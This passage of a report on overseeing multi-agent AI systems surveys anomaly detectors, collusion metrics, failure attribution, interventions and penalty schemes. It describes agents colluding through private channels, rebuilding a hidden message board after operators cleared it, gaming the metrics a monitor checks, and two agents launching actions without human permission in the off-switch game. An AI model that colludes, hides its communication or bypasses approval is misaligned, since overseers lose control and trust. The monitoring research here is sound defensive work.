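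The graph leaves out most of what the messages mean. Fifty messages in an hour could be a quarrel or a productive repair session. The observer can use the graph to choose which messages to read, but it should seldom intervene based on the graph alone.

### Detecting a gradual change

Suppose agents that share no task normally contact each other 10 times an hour across the whole group, and the operator sets an alarm for any hour with more than 25 such contacts. The rate could then double to 20 and stay there for weeks without triggering the alarm.

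CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses until they become large enough to matter. The operator first chooses an allowance, which is the number of extra contacts to tolerate each hour. With a normal rate of 10 and an allowance of 3, the observer calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - 13)

Here x_t is the number of contacts in hour t, and S_t is the running total after that hour. The total starts at 0 and grows only in hours with more than 13 contacts. Because it can't fall below 0, a quiet night doesn't offset a busy morning that follows. The observer raises an alarm when the total passes 12.

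| Hour | Contacts | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 + 12 - 13 = -1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 + 15 - 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 + 17 - 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 + 20 - 13 | 13 (alarm) |

No hour came close to the fixed limit of 25, but the total passed 12 in the fourth hour. CUSUM would also catch everything that the fixed limit catches, because a single hour with 26 contacts adds 13 to the total. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If contacts rose to 15 an hour and stayed there, the total would grow by 2 an hour and pass 12 in the seventh hour, but if they rose only to 13 an hour, the total would never grow.

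The last hour in which the total was 0 gives an estimate of when the change began. In the example this is hour 1, so an investigator would start with the messages from hour 2.

A lower allowance or limit brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. The operator can choose between settings by running each on several weeks of ordinary traffic and counting the alarms. Busy and quiet times of day need separate normal rates, or the observer will raise an alarm every morning. The operator should also update these rates slowly, because otherwise a gradual change can be absorbed into the normal rate before the total reaches the limit.

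CUSUM follows one number at a time, so an operator would do better to start with a few totals for the whole group, such as contacts outside assigned tasks and requests to a shared database. With a separate detector on each of the 380 possible edges, false alarms would add up even if each detector rarely raised one.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A detector can also learn the normal pattern from examples, so nobody has to choose which metric to track. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) is such a detector, with three layers that log the agents' work, detect unusual runs and explain them.

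The logging layer records when the application and each agent start and finish, as well as every language model call, tool call, and error. Most software for running agents can supply these data. The researchers tested the system on two platforms, CrewAI and LangGraph.

The detection layer uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly, so the detector flags a run when the difference between the original and the reconstruction passes a threshold. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application to supply the data.

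One autoencoder takes as input 35 figures about each agent's work, such as how long it took, how much text it processed, how many of its tool calls failed and how often it repeated an action. Another takes embeddings of the text the agents' language models wrote. Both process the records in order, so they can respond to changes in the workflow as well as to single odd values. A combined version is trained on the compressed numbers the two produce.

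In the explanation layer, one language-model agent reads a flagged run and either names the type of failure or decides the run was normal. A second agent then looks for the worker agent that caused the failure.

The applications had three to five agents each and did jobs such as planning a trip or reviewing house inspections. In some failures, the models themselves invented facts or gave biased answers. In others, an attacker tampered with the user's prompt, a web page or a database. Half of the 200 test runs in each scenario contained a failure. The table compares the combined autoencoder with GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output separately.

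| Failure | Autoencoder: recall | Autoencoder: false positive rate | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Biased answers | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Attack through the user's prompt | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Attack through a web page | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Poisoned database | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

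The autoencoder did best on the web page attack, which sent an agent from one deceptive link to the next, changing the whole course of the run. LogBERT, an older method that learns only the normal order of log events, did about equally well on this attack. Bias leaves few traces in the course of a run, and GPT-4o was much better at detecting it. With the poisoned database, the combined autoencoder flagged normal runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. The text-only autoencoder did better there, with a recall of 0.71 and a false positive rate of 0.28, so combining signals can make a detector worse.

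The combined autoencoder's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.057 seconds on average, while the fastest method based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. The autoencoder could therefore serve as the first stage of a cascade.

False alarms would still be a problem. The combined autoencoder had an average recall of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.27 across all the scenarios. If the invented company ran 200 jobs a day and two of them failed, the detector would catch one or two failures and raise about 53 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues' classification agent cut the false positive rate by roughly 60%, which would leave about 21 false alarms a day. But it often mistook attacks for ordinary invented facts, so the people who handle the alarms shouldn't rely on its labels.

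The detector can also fail when the operator changes the system. When the researchers gave the trip-planning agents a weather tool, the false positive rate rose from 0.25 to 0.89. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the rate only to 0.27. Retraining the detector takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, but the operator first has to collect normal runs with the new tool. The operator also needs some labelled failures, because Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold using a set of runs that was half failures.

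These results show that a detector can learn how a small team's work normally proceeds. They provide less evidence about collective failures, because each test used a fault in one model or an attack on what the agents read, and none involved agents that worked correctly but had incompatible instructions. The teams also followed a fixed workflow, while twenty coding agents take on different tasks every day and may have no stable pattern to learn.

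### Finding the odd agent in a graph

An alarm about a whole run doesn't identify which agent needs attention. Some detectors use the traffic graph to pick out individual agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a new graph after each round of conversation. Each node holds an embedding of what the agent has written, and each edge holds an embedding of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network then updates each agent's embedding with information from the agents that write to it. After several updates, the embedding reflects both what the agent wrote and what it received, and the network uses it to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack.

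G-Safeguard needs recorded attacks for training, with a label for each agent. These came from simulated groups in which some agents were told to spread false information. The detector trained on groups of eight agents and then ran in groups of 20 to 80, where it also blocked messages from the agents it flagged. In a group of 65, the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%. A company could therefore train the detector on a small group, which takes far fewer language model runs.

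Labelled attacks are scarce outside the laboratory, and future attacks may look different. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains only on normal runs. It creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' embeddings, and a network learns to separate these from the unaltered ones. The network takes as input each agent's own text, its neighbours' text and the average for the whole group. During use, the agent that least resembles the others gets the highest anomaly score.

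Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked agent above a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%. G-Safeguard scored 94–100% when it was trained on labelled attacks of the same type as those in the test, while BlindGuard, which used no labelled attacks, scored 60–94%. When the researchers trained on attacks through prompts and tested on attacks through agents' memories, G-Safeguard's score fell to 60–64% and BlindGuard scored 73–79%. In the main tests, exactly three agents were under attack and the detectors flagged the three agents with the highest scores, but an operator would not know how many to flag.

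A detector may also have to work on a group structure that wasn't in its training data. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all the agents communicate through one in the centre, and a tree has several levels. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested its own detector, FGLGuard, on these three structures and on random connections. After training on random connections, FGLGuard had an AUC of 80% to 85% on the other structures. After training on a chain, tree or star, its AUC on random connections was only 56% to 60%. An operator whose agents form new connections every day should therefore train the detector on varied structures.

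BlindGuard did no better than guessing in these tests, scoring 47% to 52% on chains, trees and stars. These results appear to contradict those of Miao and colleagues, who used the same structures, but the newer scores are for whole runs and theirs are for individual agents, which may explain part of the gap. Given this disagreement, operators have good reason to test any such detector on their own traffic before relying on it.

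A deeper problem with looking for the odd agent out is that most of the group may be misbehaving. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty coding agents adopt the same harmful shortcut and five don't. If similarity is 1 between agents that behave alike and 0 between agents that don't, each of the fifteen has an average similarity of 0.75 to the group, and each of the five has 0.25. A detector that scores agents as BlindGuard does would flag the five that behave well. Such detectors suit attacks on a few members of a healthy group. To detect a change in the whole group, the observer has to compare the group's current behavior with its past behavior, as CUSUM does.

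### Comparing outcomes to detect collusion

Colluding agents may look normal, because operators usually want agents to cooperate. One way to detect collusion is to compare what the group achieved with what it would have achieved without colluding. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks that have an explicit score, such as sharing out software tickets, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. The agents first discuss the task, then each makes its own choices.

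Let F(x) be the group's score when its members make the set of choices x. A coalition is a subset S of at least two agents. Nakamura and colleagues call it collusive at level Δ if

F(x*) - F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

Here x* is the set of choices the group makes when nobody colludes, x_S is what the coalition chose, and x_rest is a baseline for everyone else's choices. If the group scores 100 without collusion and 88 with it, the loss is 12. Strictly, x* should be the best possible set of choices, but in practice the researchers take it from a normal run under the same rules.

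This loss, known as regret, can be small even when the coalition benefits. In the hospital task, some pairs received instructions to help themselves without lowering the group's total. When such a pair included the agent that distributes shared supplies, the group's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the regret of groups without a coalition.

The observer therefore also needs to see how the agents share the benefits. An agent's individual regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. Suppose each member of a two-agent coalition could have earned 1 more point, while each of the other four agents on the team could have earned 6 more. The coalition's advantage is then 5, which means its members came much closer to their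 best available results than the other agents did.

Nakamura and colleagues used this measure to test whether agents collude when they get the chance. They opened a private channel between two agents and compared the results with groups that had only a public channel. GPT-5.4 also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the message score rose by a point or more in only 2. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward, each measure rose in 15 of the 19.

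The count of 11 is weak evidence that models collude unprompted, because the advantage would rise by chance in about half the models even if the channel had no effect. A count of 15 or more would happen by chance only about once in a hundred trials, so the instruction probably made a difference. The researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel, which could help any two agents coordinate.

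### Auditing plans apart from actions

Nakamura and colleagues found that agents' messages often don't match their outcomes. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage although their messages looked harmless. Across the 19 models, the message and outcome measures had a weak negative correlation.

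The observer should therefore judge plans and outcomes separately before it combines them.

| | Outcome favours the coalition | Outcome looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Messages contain a plan to collude | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or a plan the agents dropped |
| Messages look harmless | Hidden collusion, or a harmless cause | No sign of collusion |

An observer that read only the messages would treat every abandoned plan as a success, and a program that compared only outcomes would miss a plan that failed but might work later. The cell for hidden collusion needs the most caution, because two agents can also gain an advantage through skill, luck or a better starting position.

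Hostile language in a prompt is a poor guide to how much colluding agents will gain. In one test with Kimi K2 agents, simply telling a pair to maximise their joint reward gave them a larger advantage than prompts that urged deception and manipulation. An agent's role matters more. In the hospital task, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent in charge of supplies. Department agents could do less because they had fewer choices. At the invented company, the orchestrator and the agent that releases new versions deserve the closest attention for the same reason.

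Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which agents form the coalition. The company's observer would have to search for it among 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If a test flagged 1% of innocent pairs, it would raise about two false alarms on every pass. The observer should first narrow the search with other evidence, such as new edges in the traffic graph or files that only two agents open.

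Coding work also lacks a formula for the best possible result. The company could instead compare a suspicious assignment of tickets with assignments from earlier weeks, or rerun the same job in a test environment without the private channel. Both baselines are rougher than those in the experiments, so small differences would mean little.

### Why similar agents can look like colluders

Copies of the same model often make the same choice without communicating, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their code branches. An observer that assumed the choices were independent would calculate that such a match was almost impossible by chance, and might conclude that the agents had agreed on it. Similar instructions, a shared data source or a common deadline can also lead agents to make the same choice.

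An observer that suspects two agents of coordinating should compare them with copies of the same model that can't communicate. Suppose the two agents each choose between the same ten suppliers on 40 occasions. If isolated copies with the same instructions and information match 28 times, 30 matches between the agents are unremarkable, although they would look suspicious against the 4 or so expected from random choices. A count of 39 would need an explanation. The copies must receive what each agent knew at the time, because a price rise that both agents read about could also make them switch suppliers together.

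Agents can cause harm even when they behave much as isolated copies would. Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices using a public list, and customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it. The observer should therefore report the harm and the evidence of an agreement separately. If the harm comes from agents behaving alike, an operator could use different models, but this would do little about agents that have a secret channel.

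Colluding agents can also avoid looking similar. Two bidding agents could take turns winning so that their bids differ every time. The observer would then have to look for a regular sequence of winners and compare the winning prices with the costs.

### Naming the agent and the step

After detecting a failure, the observer still has to attribute it to an agent and a step. A correct attribution lets the operator repair one agent or instruction instead of restarting the whole group. The agent that first reports an error often didn't cause it, because the error may have come from another agent.

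The root-cause agent in LumiMAS reads the log and the suspected type of failure, then looks for the first agent that introduced the problem. It did better than the comparison methods at tracing attacks and slightly worse at tracing bias and invented facts. Its prompt warns against automatically choosing agent 1, which is sensible because an early agent in a fixed workflow can seem responsible for everything that follows. The root-cause agent also depends on the classification agent, so it identifies no source if that agent wrongly labels a run normal.

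*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for failure attribution built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Language models identified the agent more accurately when given the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they went through the log step by step.

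*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) greatly improved the step-level result by having the model reason about what would have happened if a step had been different. The method found the right step in 47% of cases on the benchmark's logs from automatically built teams, and in 29% on the more complex logs from hand-built teams. An operator who acted on every answer would still usually change the wrong step. Attributions this unreliable can help a person decide where to look first, but they are not good enough for isolating an agent automatically.

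### Replaying a run with one step changed

A language model that reads a log can only predict what would have happened if a step had been different. To test the prediction with a replay, the investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue. If the failure disappears, the step probably helped cause it.

A single replay proves little, because agents may act differently each time. Suppose a new version of the company's software produces wrong invoices. At step 30, agent A introduced a rounding error, and at step 41 a testing agent approved the work without running the tests. The investigator replays the job 20 times from step 30 without changing anything, and it fails 18 times. With A's error corrected, it fails 3 times. When the investigator replays the job from step 41, it fails 19 times if nothing is changed and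 4 times if the testing agent is made to run the tests.

Either correction would probably have saved the release. By the Who&When definition, A's error is the decisive step because it came first. But the company may gain more from fixing the approval, since a working check would also catch other agents' errors. An observer that reported only the earliest cause would leave this option out.

To make replays possible, the operator has to save the agents' conversations and memories along with the files and databases they use. The replay should run on copies, so that it can't send real e-mails or delete real data. Recorded tool results can stand in for outside services up to the changed step. After that, the agents may make requests that weren't in the original run, so the investigator needs a simulated service to answer them.

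Replaying long jobs takes a lot of compute, so the investigator should first rule out as many steps as possible. The order of events helps, because a step can't have caused the failing agent's error if it couldn't have reached that agent through a message or a shared file. Nakamura and colleagues avoid replays by using tasks in which each agent makes its choices once, so they can calculate the effect of a different choice directly from the score.

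Changing one step may also fail to reveal the cause of a collective failure. If the investigator removes one of the forty edits in the date-format loop, agent A still needs the new format and agent B still needs the old one, so the loop soon resumes. Changing how the orchestrator assigned the two tasks would end the loop. The investigator should therefore test instructions and assignments as well as the actions that look wrong.

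In the fishery, even that may not be enough. Five agents that take 12 tons each empty the lake in the third month. If one of them catches nothing in the first month, the remaining 52 tons grow back to the lake's capacity of 100, and the collapse comes only one month later. The catches caused the collapse together, and no single one was decisive. The investigator would have to replay the run with a lower catch limit for all five agents, and would then attribute the failure to the lack of that limit rather than to any one agent.

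## Intervening when an alarm is raised

An observer usually has to choose an intervention before anyone knows what caused the problem. Tracing a failure can take hours of replays, and in the meantime agents A and B reverse each other's date format every few minutes. A poor choice also does harm, because the alarm may be false and other agents may depend on the agent that the observer stops.

### Nine interventions, from mild to forceful

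The table puts the options in rough order of force. Its entries are engineering judgements, not measurements.

| Intervention | Main cost | What it can't undo | Effect on agents that depend on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate: attach a note to a message or file | A little more text for every reader | Anything readers did before the note appeared | They may distrust sound work because of a mistaken note |
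| Warn: send the agent a message | A false warning can derail good work | Actions the agent has already taken | The agent may change course without telling them |
| Correct: replace a false statement or instruction | Time to establish the right answer | Copies of the error in other agents' memories | They may still work from the old version |
| Block a message | Delay, or the loss of a legitimate request | Earlier messages with the same content | The recipient may wait for it, and the sender may keep resending it |
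| Restart a discussion | Every turn since the restart point | Actions outside the discussion | They lose useful facts along with the errors |
| Roll back files or data | Good work done since the saved version | E-mails, payments and releases to customers | Their newer work may rely on files that no longer exist |
| Cut a link between two agents | Their joint work | What they have already told each other | Others may have to relay messages between them |
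| Isolate an agent | Its output, and the time to brief a replacement | Its earlier messages and edits | They wait for its results and for any files it has locked |
| Pause the group | All work, including urgent work | Jobs already running on outside services | Users and outside systems get no answer |

An agent can ignore the milder interventions. For example, a note on agent A's latest edit might mention that B has removed the same change twice today. That could be enough to stop A if it has some freedom in how it does its task, but not if its instructions require the new format.

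Rolling back files can break work that had nothing to do with the failure. If the observer restores yesterday's version of the date function, a report that another agent has just finished using today's version stops working, and that agent's memory still describes the newer version. The observer should use the storage log to find which accounts read the newer version and notify those agents.

Isolation needs similar preparation. The observer should use the traffic graph to find the agents waiting for the target, release any locks the target holds and tell the orchestrator the reason for the isolation. Otherwise, the waiting agents will time out and set off their own alarms, and the orchestrator may give A's task to a fresh agent, which will make the same edit and restart the loop.

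Cutting a channel doesn't remove the agents' reason for using it. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' hidden message board during the July incident without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again. He argues that removing rogue groups tends to leave the more persistent and covert ones. One incident is weak evidence for a general tendency, but it is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after an intervention seems to have worked.

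### A rule for deciding

An intervention is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > c

Here p is the chance that the failure is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, e is the share of that loss the intervention would prevent, and c is the cost of intervening. Suppose the date-format loop would waste $500 of work. Isolating one of the agents now would save 80% of that and cost $20 in delays. The expected saving is $400 × p, so the observer should act when p is above 5%.

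The observer should estimate p from how often earlier alarms of the same kind turned out to be real, rather than use the detector's score as p. At the invented company, the combined autoencoder that Solomon and colleagues tested would raise about 55 alarms a day, of which one or two would be real. That makes p about 3%, which is too low to justify isolating an agent but may justify a warning. The table compares three interventions for the same $500 loss, with invented costs and effects.

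| Intervention | Share of loss averted | Cost | Better than doing nothing when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | 30% | $2 | 1.3% |
| Isolate the agent | 80% | $20 | 5% |
| Pause the group | 95% | $100 | 21% |

The observer also has to compare the interventions with each other. Isolation costs $18 more than a warning and averts another $250 of a real loss, so it is the better choice only when p is above about 7%. Pausing the group costs $80 more than isolation but averts at most another $75, so at these prices it is not the best choice even when failure is certain. If the possible loss were $5,000, a pause would be the best choice when p was above about 11%.

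Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because it raises L. If an agent is about to delete customer data worth $50,000, the $20 intervention is worthwhile at a probability as low as 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small, which is another reason for the gateway to hold every such action for review.

An irreversible intervention has a higher threshold because its cost includes anything lost if the alarm is false. For example, cancelling an A2A task is permanent, and if briefing a new agent brings the total cost to $80, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. Holding the agent's next request at the gateway for ten minutes might cost $2 and still prevent 80% of the loss, which would put the threshold at 0.5%.

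Delay usually reduces e. If isolation would save 80% of the loss now but only 40% in an hour, waiting doubles the threshold to 10%. Waiting may still be better if a check during that hour would settle whether the failure is real. At a p of 6%, acting now has an expected gain of $4, while waiting has an expected gain of $10.80, because the observer then spends the $20 on isolation only if the failure is real and isolation would save $200. At a p of 30%, acting now is better, with an expected gain of $100 compared with $54 for waiting. The expected gains are equal at a p of about 9%.

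So the observer should wait for the check when p is below 9%, even though isolation would be worthwhile from 5%. But if all the harm would occur within the hour, waiting has no benefit and the threshold returns to 5%. The calculation assumes that the check is free and always right, which favours waiting.

### Restarting a discussion before it fails

A restart can help when a discussion has gone wrong but has not yet led to any action. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested this with a detective game called WhoDunitEnv in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They call an agent "rogue" if its errors cause the group to fail. Such an agent is usually confused rather than hostile.

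In the two-role version of the game, one agent has a description of the culprit and the other has descriptions of all ten suspects. The first agent asks questions until it is ready to accuse someone, which ends the game. In the equal-role version, every agent knows all 20 suspects and holds a few facts about the culprit. On its turn, an agent can share a fact, accuse a suspect or pass. In both versions, one hasty accusation loses the game for everyone.

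The monitor looks for uncertainty at the moments when an agent writes a suspect's number. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If an option has probability q, its "surprise" is -log q, so unlikely options have high surprise. The monitor calculates three measures from these values:

- Entropy is the average surprise, H = -Σ q log q.
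- Varentropy is the variance of the surprise, V = Σ q (-log q - H)².
- Kurtosis measures how much of that variance comes from extreme values, K = Σ q (-log q - H)⁴ / V².

An agent that assigns a 90% probability to one suspect and 10% to another has an entropy of 0.33. An even split between two suspects gives an entropy of 0.69, and an even split among ten gives 2.30. The monitor takes the highest value of each measure in the agent's latest output.

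A simple classifier then combines some or all of these measures with the turn number to estimate the chance that the game will be won. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor triggers a reset. Barbi and colleagues trained the classifier on 210 games labelled as won or lost, and used another 90 games to choose the combination of measures, the shape of the formula and the threshold.

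Ignoring the extra turns, a restart is worthwhile when the current game is less likely to succeed than a new one. Llama 3.1 70B won 54% of its games with two roles, and the thresholds chosen for its two agents were 0.55 and 0.50. These are much more cautious than the 5% threshold for isolating an agent, because a restart can discard a game the agents would have won, and they may lose the next one.

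How far back a reset can go depends on what the agents have already done. In the detective game they have only exchanged information, so a reset can restart the whole game. In GovSim, the fishing test described earlier, the agents cannot put back the fish they have caught, so a reset returns them only to the start of their last discussion and erases their memory of it.

The next table gives the results on 180 test games, averaged over three or four runs. In the two-role version, each agent has its own monitor and its own reset allowance.

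| Model | Two roles: won without resets | Two roles: won with one reset | Two roles: won with two resets | Equal roles: gain from one reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 69% | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 64% | 69% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60% | 70% | 72% | 4.5 points |

A second reset helped much less than the first. With two roles, one reset raised the success rate by an average of 9.0 points and made games 1.6 times as long as without resets. Allowing a second raised the total gain to 11.8 points and made games 1.9 times their original length. With equal roles, the second reset brought no further gain. If one reset fails, the observer should probably try something else.

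The timing of the reset accounted for most of the benefit. Random resets raised Qwen's success rate with two roles by less than 3 points, while resets triggered by the trained monitor raised it by about 10. The monitor also helped at difficulty levels it had not been trained on. After training on games with ten suspects, it raised Llama's success rate by 14 points with six suspects and by about 12 with fourteen, each with a single reset.

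In GovSim, resets raised the share of runs in which Qwen 1.5 110B kept the fishery alive from 35% to 55%. With only 20 runs, the margin of error on each figure is about 20 points, so the true effect could be small. GPT-4o already kept the fishery alive in every run, but resets raised its efficiency in using the fish from 69% to 76%.

Barbi and colleagues also read 50 cases in which the monitor had triggered a reset. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information, and in 28% an agent was repeating a question, had lost track of its role or had forgotten a fact. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24%. In addition, 20% of games failed without triggering the monitor.

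All of these models date from 2024. Newer ones may get confused less often or show it differently, so the same gains can't be assumed. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, so an operator whose provider releases none cannot use it. Barbi and colleagues used only the ten most likely tokens because they could not assume access to the full list for commercial models. The method does not help a group that always fails, because training the monitor requires some successes. Two smaller models had almost none in GovSim, so the monitor could not be trained for them.

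### Correcting agents while they work

A restart discards good work along with bad. SupervisorAgent (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*) makes smaller changes while the agents keep working. Its rule-based filter calls a language model only when an agent encounters an explicit error, behaves inefficiently or receives an excessively long result, such as the raw code of a web page.

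The supervising model sees the overall task, the agent's own part of it, the agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. If the problem is inefficiency, it also sees the trace of all the agents. It then makes one of three kinds of intervention:

- For an error, it adds a hint, replaces the faulty information or sends another agent to verify the facts.
- For inefficient behaviour, it adds a hint or approves the behaviour and lets it continue.
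- For an excessively long result, it substitutes a shorter, cleaner version.

The option to approve is useful because repetition is sometimes the best way to do a job. In one case where it clearly wasn't, an agent was paging through a company's blog by hand, and the supervisor told it to use a search tool. Supervision cut the number of steps on this task by 43% and the tokens by more than 70%.

Lin and colleagues added the system to Smolagent, an existing group of agents, and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of general problem-solving tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the model. Average token use fell by about 30%, from 528,000 to 371,000 per task, while accuracy stayed at 50.9%. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 51.2% on tasks of medium difficulty and rose from 19.2% to 26.9% on the hardest, but each change amounts to only two tasks. The results are therefore evidence that the system reduces token use, but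 not that it improves accuracy.

Smolagent also left a lot of room for savings. Another system in the same comparison, AWorld, reached 60% accuracy with 128,000 tokens per task and no supervisor. The two systems have different tools, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but an operator might save more by choosing a better group of agents than by supervising a wasteful one. Supervision also helped on some simpler work. It cut token use by 24% and slightly improved accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

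Replacing what an agent reads is riskier than adding a hint. If the observer removes an important line from a web page, the agent has no sign that anything is missing. The observer should store the original next to the edited version and let the agent ask for it.

### Penalties and written bans

Hints and corrections suit agents that fail by mistake, but they may do little when an agent profits from the failure. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market to compare a written ban on collusion with a system of penalties as remedies for this problem.

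Two firms, each run by a language-model agent, sold the same two products over many rounds. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their total output of it rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm made mostly one product and faced little competition in selling it.

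The penalties came from a governance graph, a public, machine-readable file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, then fined, then suspended. A detection program, which uses no language model, checks the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes in quantity or specialisation in one product. A separate controller can make only the moves the graph lists, and it logs each one.

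Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The graph also lets warnings and suspensions expire, and two consecutive rounds of healthier competition earn a firm a credit that lowers its fine by one step. Every round, both agents receive a notice of their status and how to recover.

The aim is to make collusion unprofitable even for an agent that cares only about money. If d is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty and g is the extra profit from colluding, then penalties deter collusion when

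d × S ≥ g

If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and is penalized half the time, the penalty must be at least $600 to deter it. An observer that detects collusion more reliably can therefore deter it with smaller fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each market with the outcome expected if each firm had made its best response to the other.

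| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. In markets with two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average score rose under the ban, from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph lowered the average score for all six pairings.

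The ban's failure seems to conflict with the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that one paragraph of instructions almost completely stopped harmful ideas from spreading. A likely explanation is that their agents gained nothing by passing the ideas on, while the firms had been told to maximise profit and collusion was profitable. Before relying on a written rule, an operator should check whether the agents' other instructions reward breaking it.

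The penalties worked through enforcement as well as threat. The controller acted in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. This restraint was sensible because suspending one of two firms leaves customers with a single seller, which is the harm the penalties are supposed to prevent.

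The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The detection program monitored concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score was based on the same two measures. The agents could have learned to keep both low without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall was the fines. The agents under the governance graph also received regular notices, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the information.

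Coding agents have no profits to fine, but the invented company could use a similar graph of permissions. An agent that reversed a colleague's work three times could lose the right to change shared files without review, and regain it after two approved changes. Even if the agents didn't respond to the incentive, the review would stop the next reversal.

### Why correcting one agent may not correct the group

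An observer can correct the right agent without preventing the group from failing. In the fishery, for example, the agents would still overfish the lake if only one of the five cut its catch from 12 tons to the sustainable 10.

Barbi and colleagues found something similar in the detective game. When they reset only the agent that had triggered the alarm and kept the shared discussion, Qwen's success rate was 56.6%, compared with 59.8% without intervention, though that difference could be chance. Resetting the whole discussion raised the rate to 70.1%. Perhaps resetting only the agent did not help because it then read the same false statements again.

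Stopping agents raises the same problem. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show mathematically that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together. They start from a model in which a single agent can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide.

A human who never made mistakes would approve every good action and stop every bad one, so the agent could not lose by waiting. Since people do make mistakes, the agent waits only if it is uncertain enough about its own judgement. Suppose it expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, it will wait when

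|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent on its own waits if μ is between -0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If the other agent is switched off, waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48, so each agent waits.

When both agents are running, their campaigns share a budget, with 40% for the first and 60% for the second. Suppose both agents begin by waiting. The first agent's expected value is 0.39 if it keeps waiting and 0.41 if it launches its campaign without permission. Once it launches, the second agent's expected value is 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching. Both agents therefore launch, and neither gains by going back to waiting.

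Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other's campaign, so the agent stops waiting and launches its own to rule out that result.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when the agents' contributions simply add up. If running both campaigns were worth the sum of running each alone, agents that wait when acting alone would also wait when acting together. Two coding agents come close to this condition if they work on unrelated files, but not if they edit the same function. This is another reason to give agents separate files and resources where possible.

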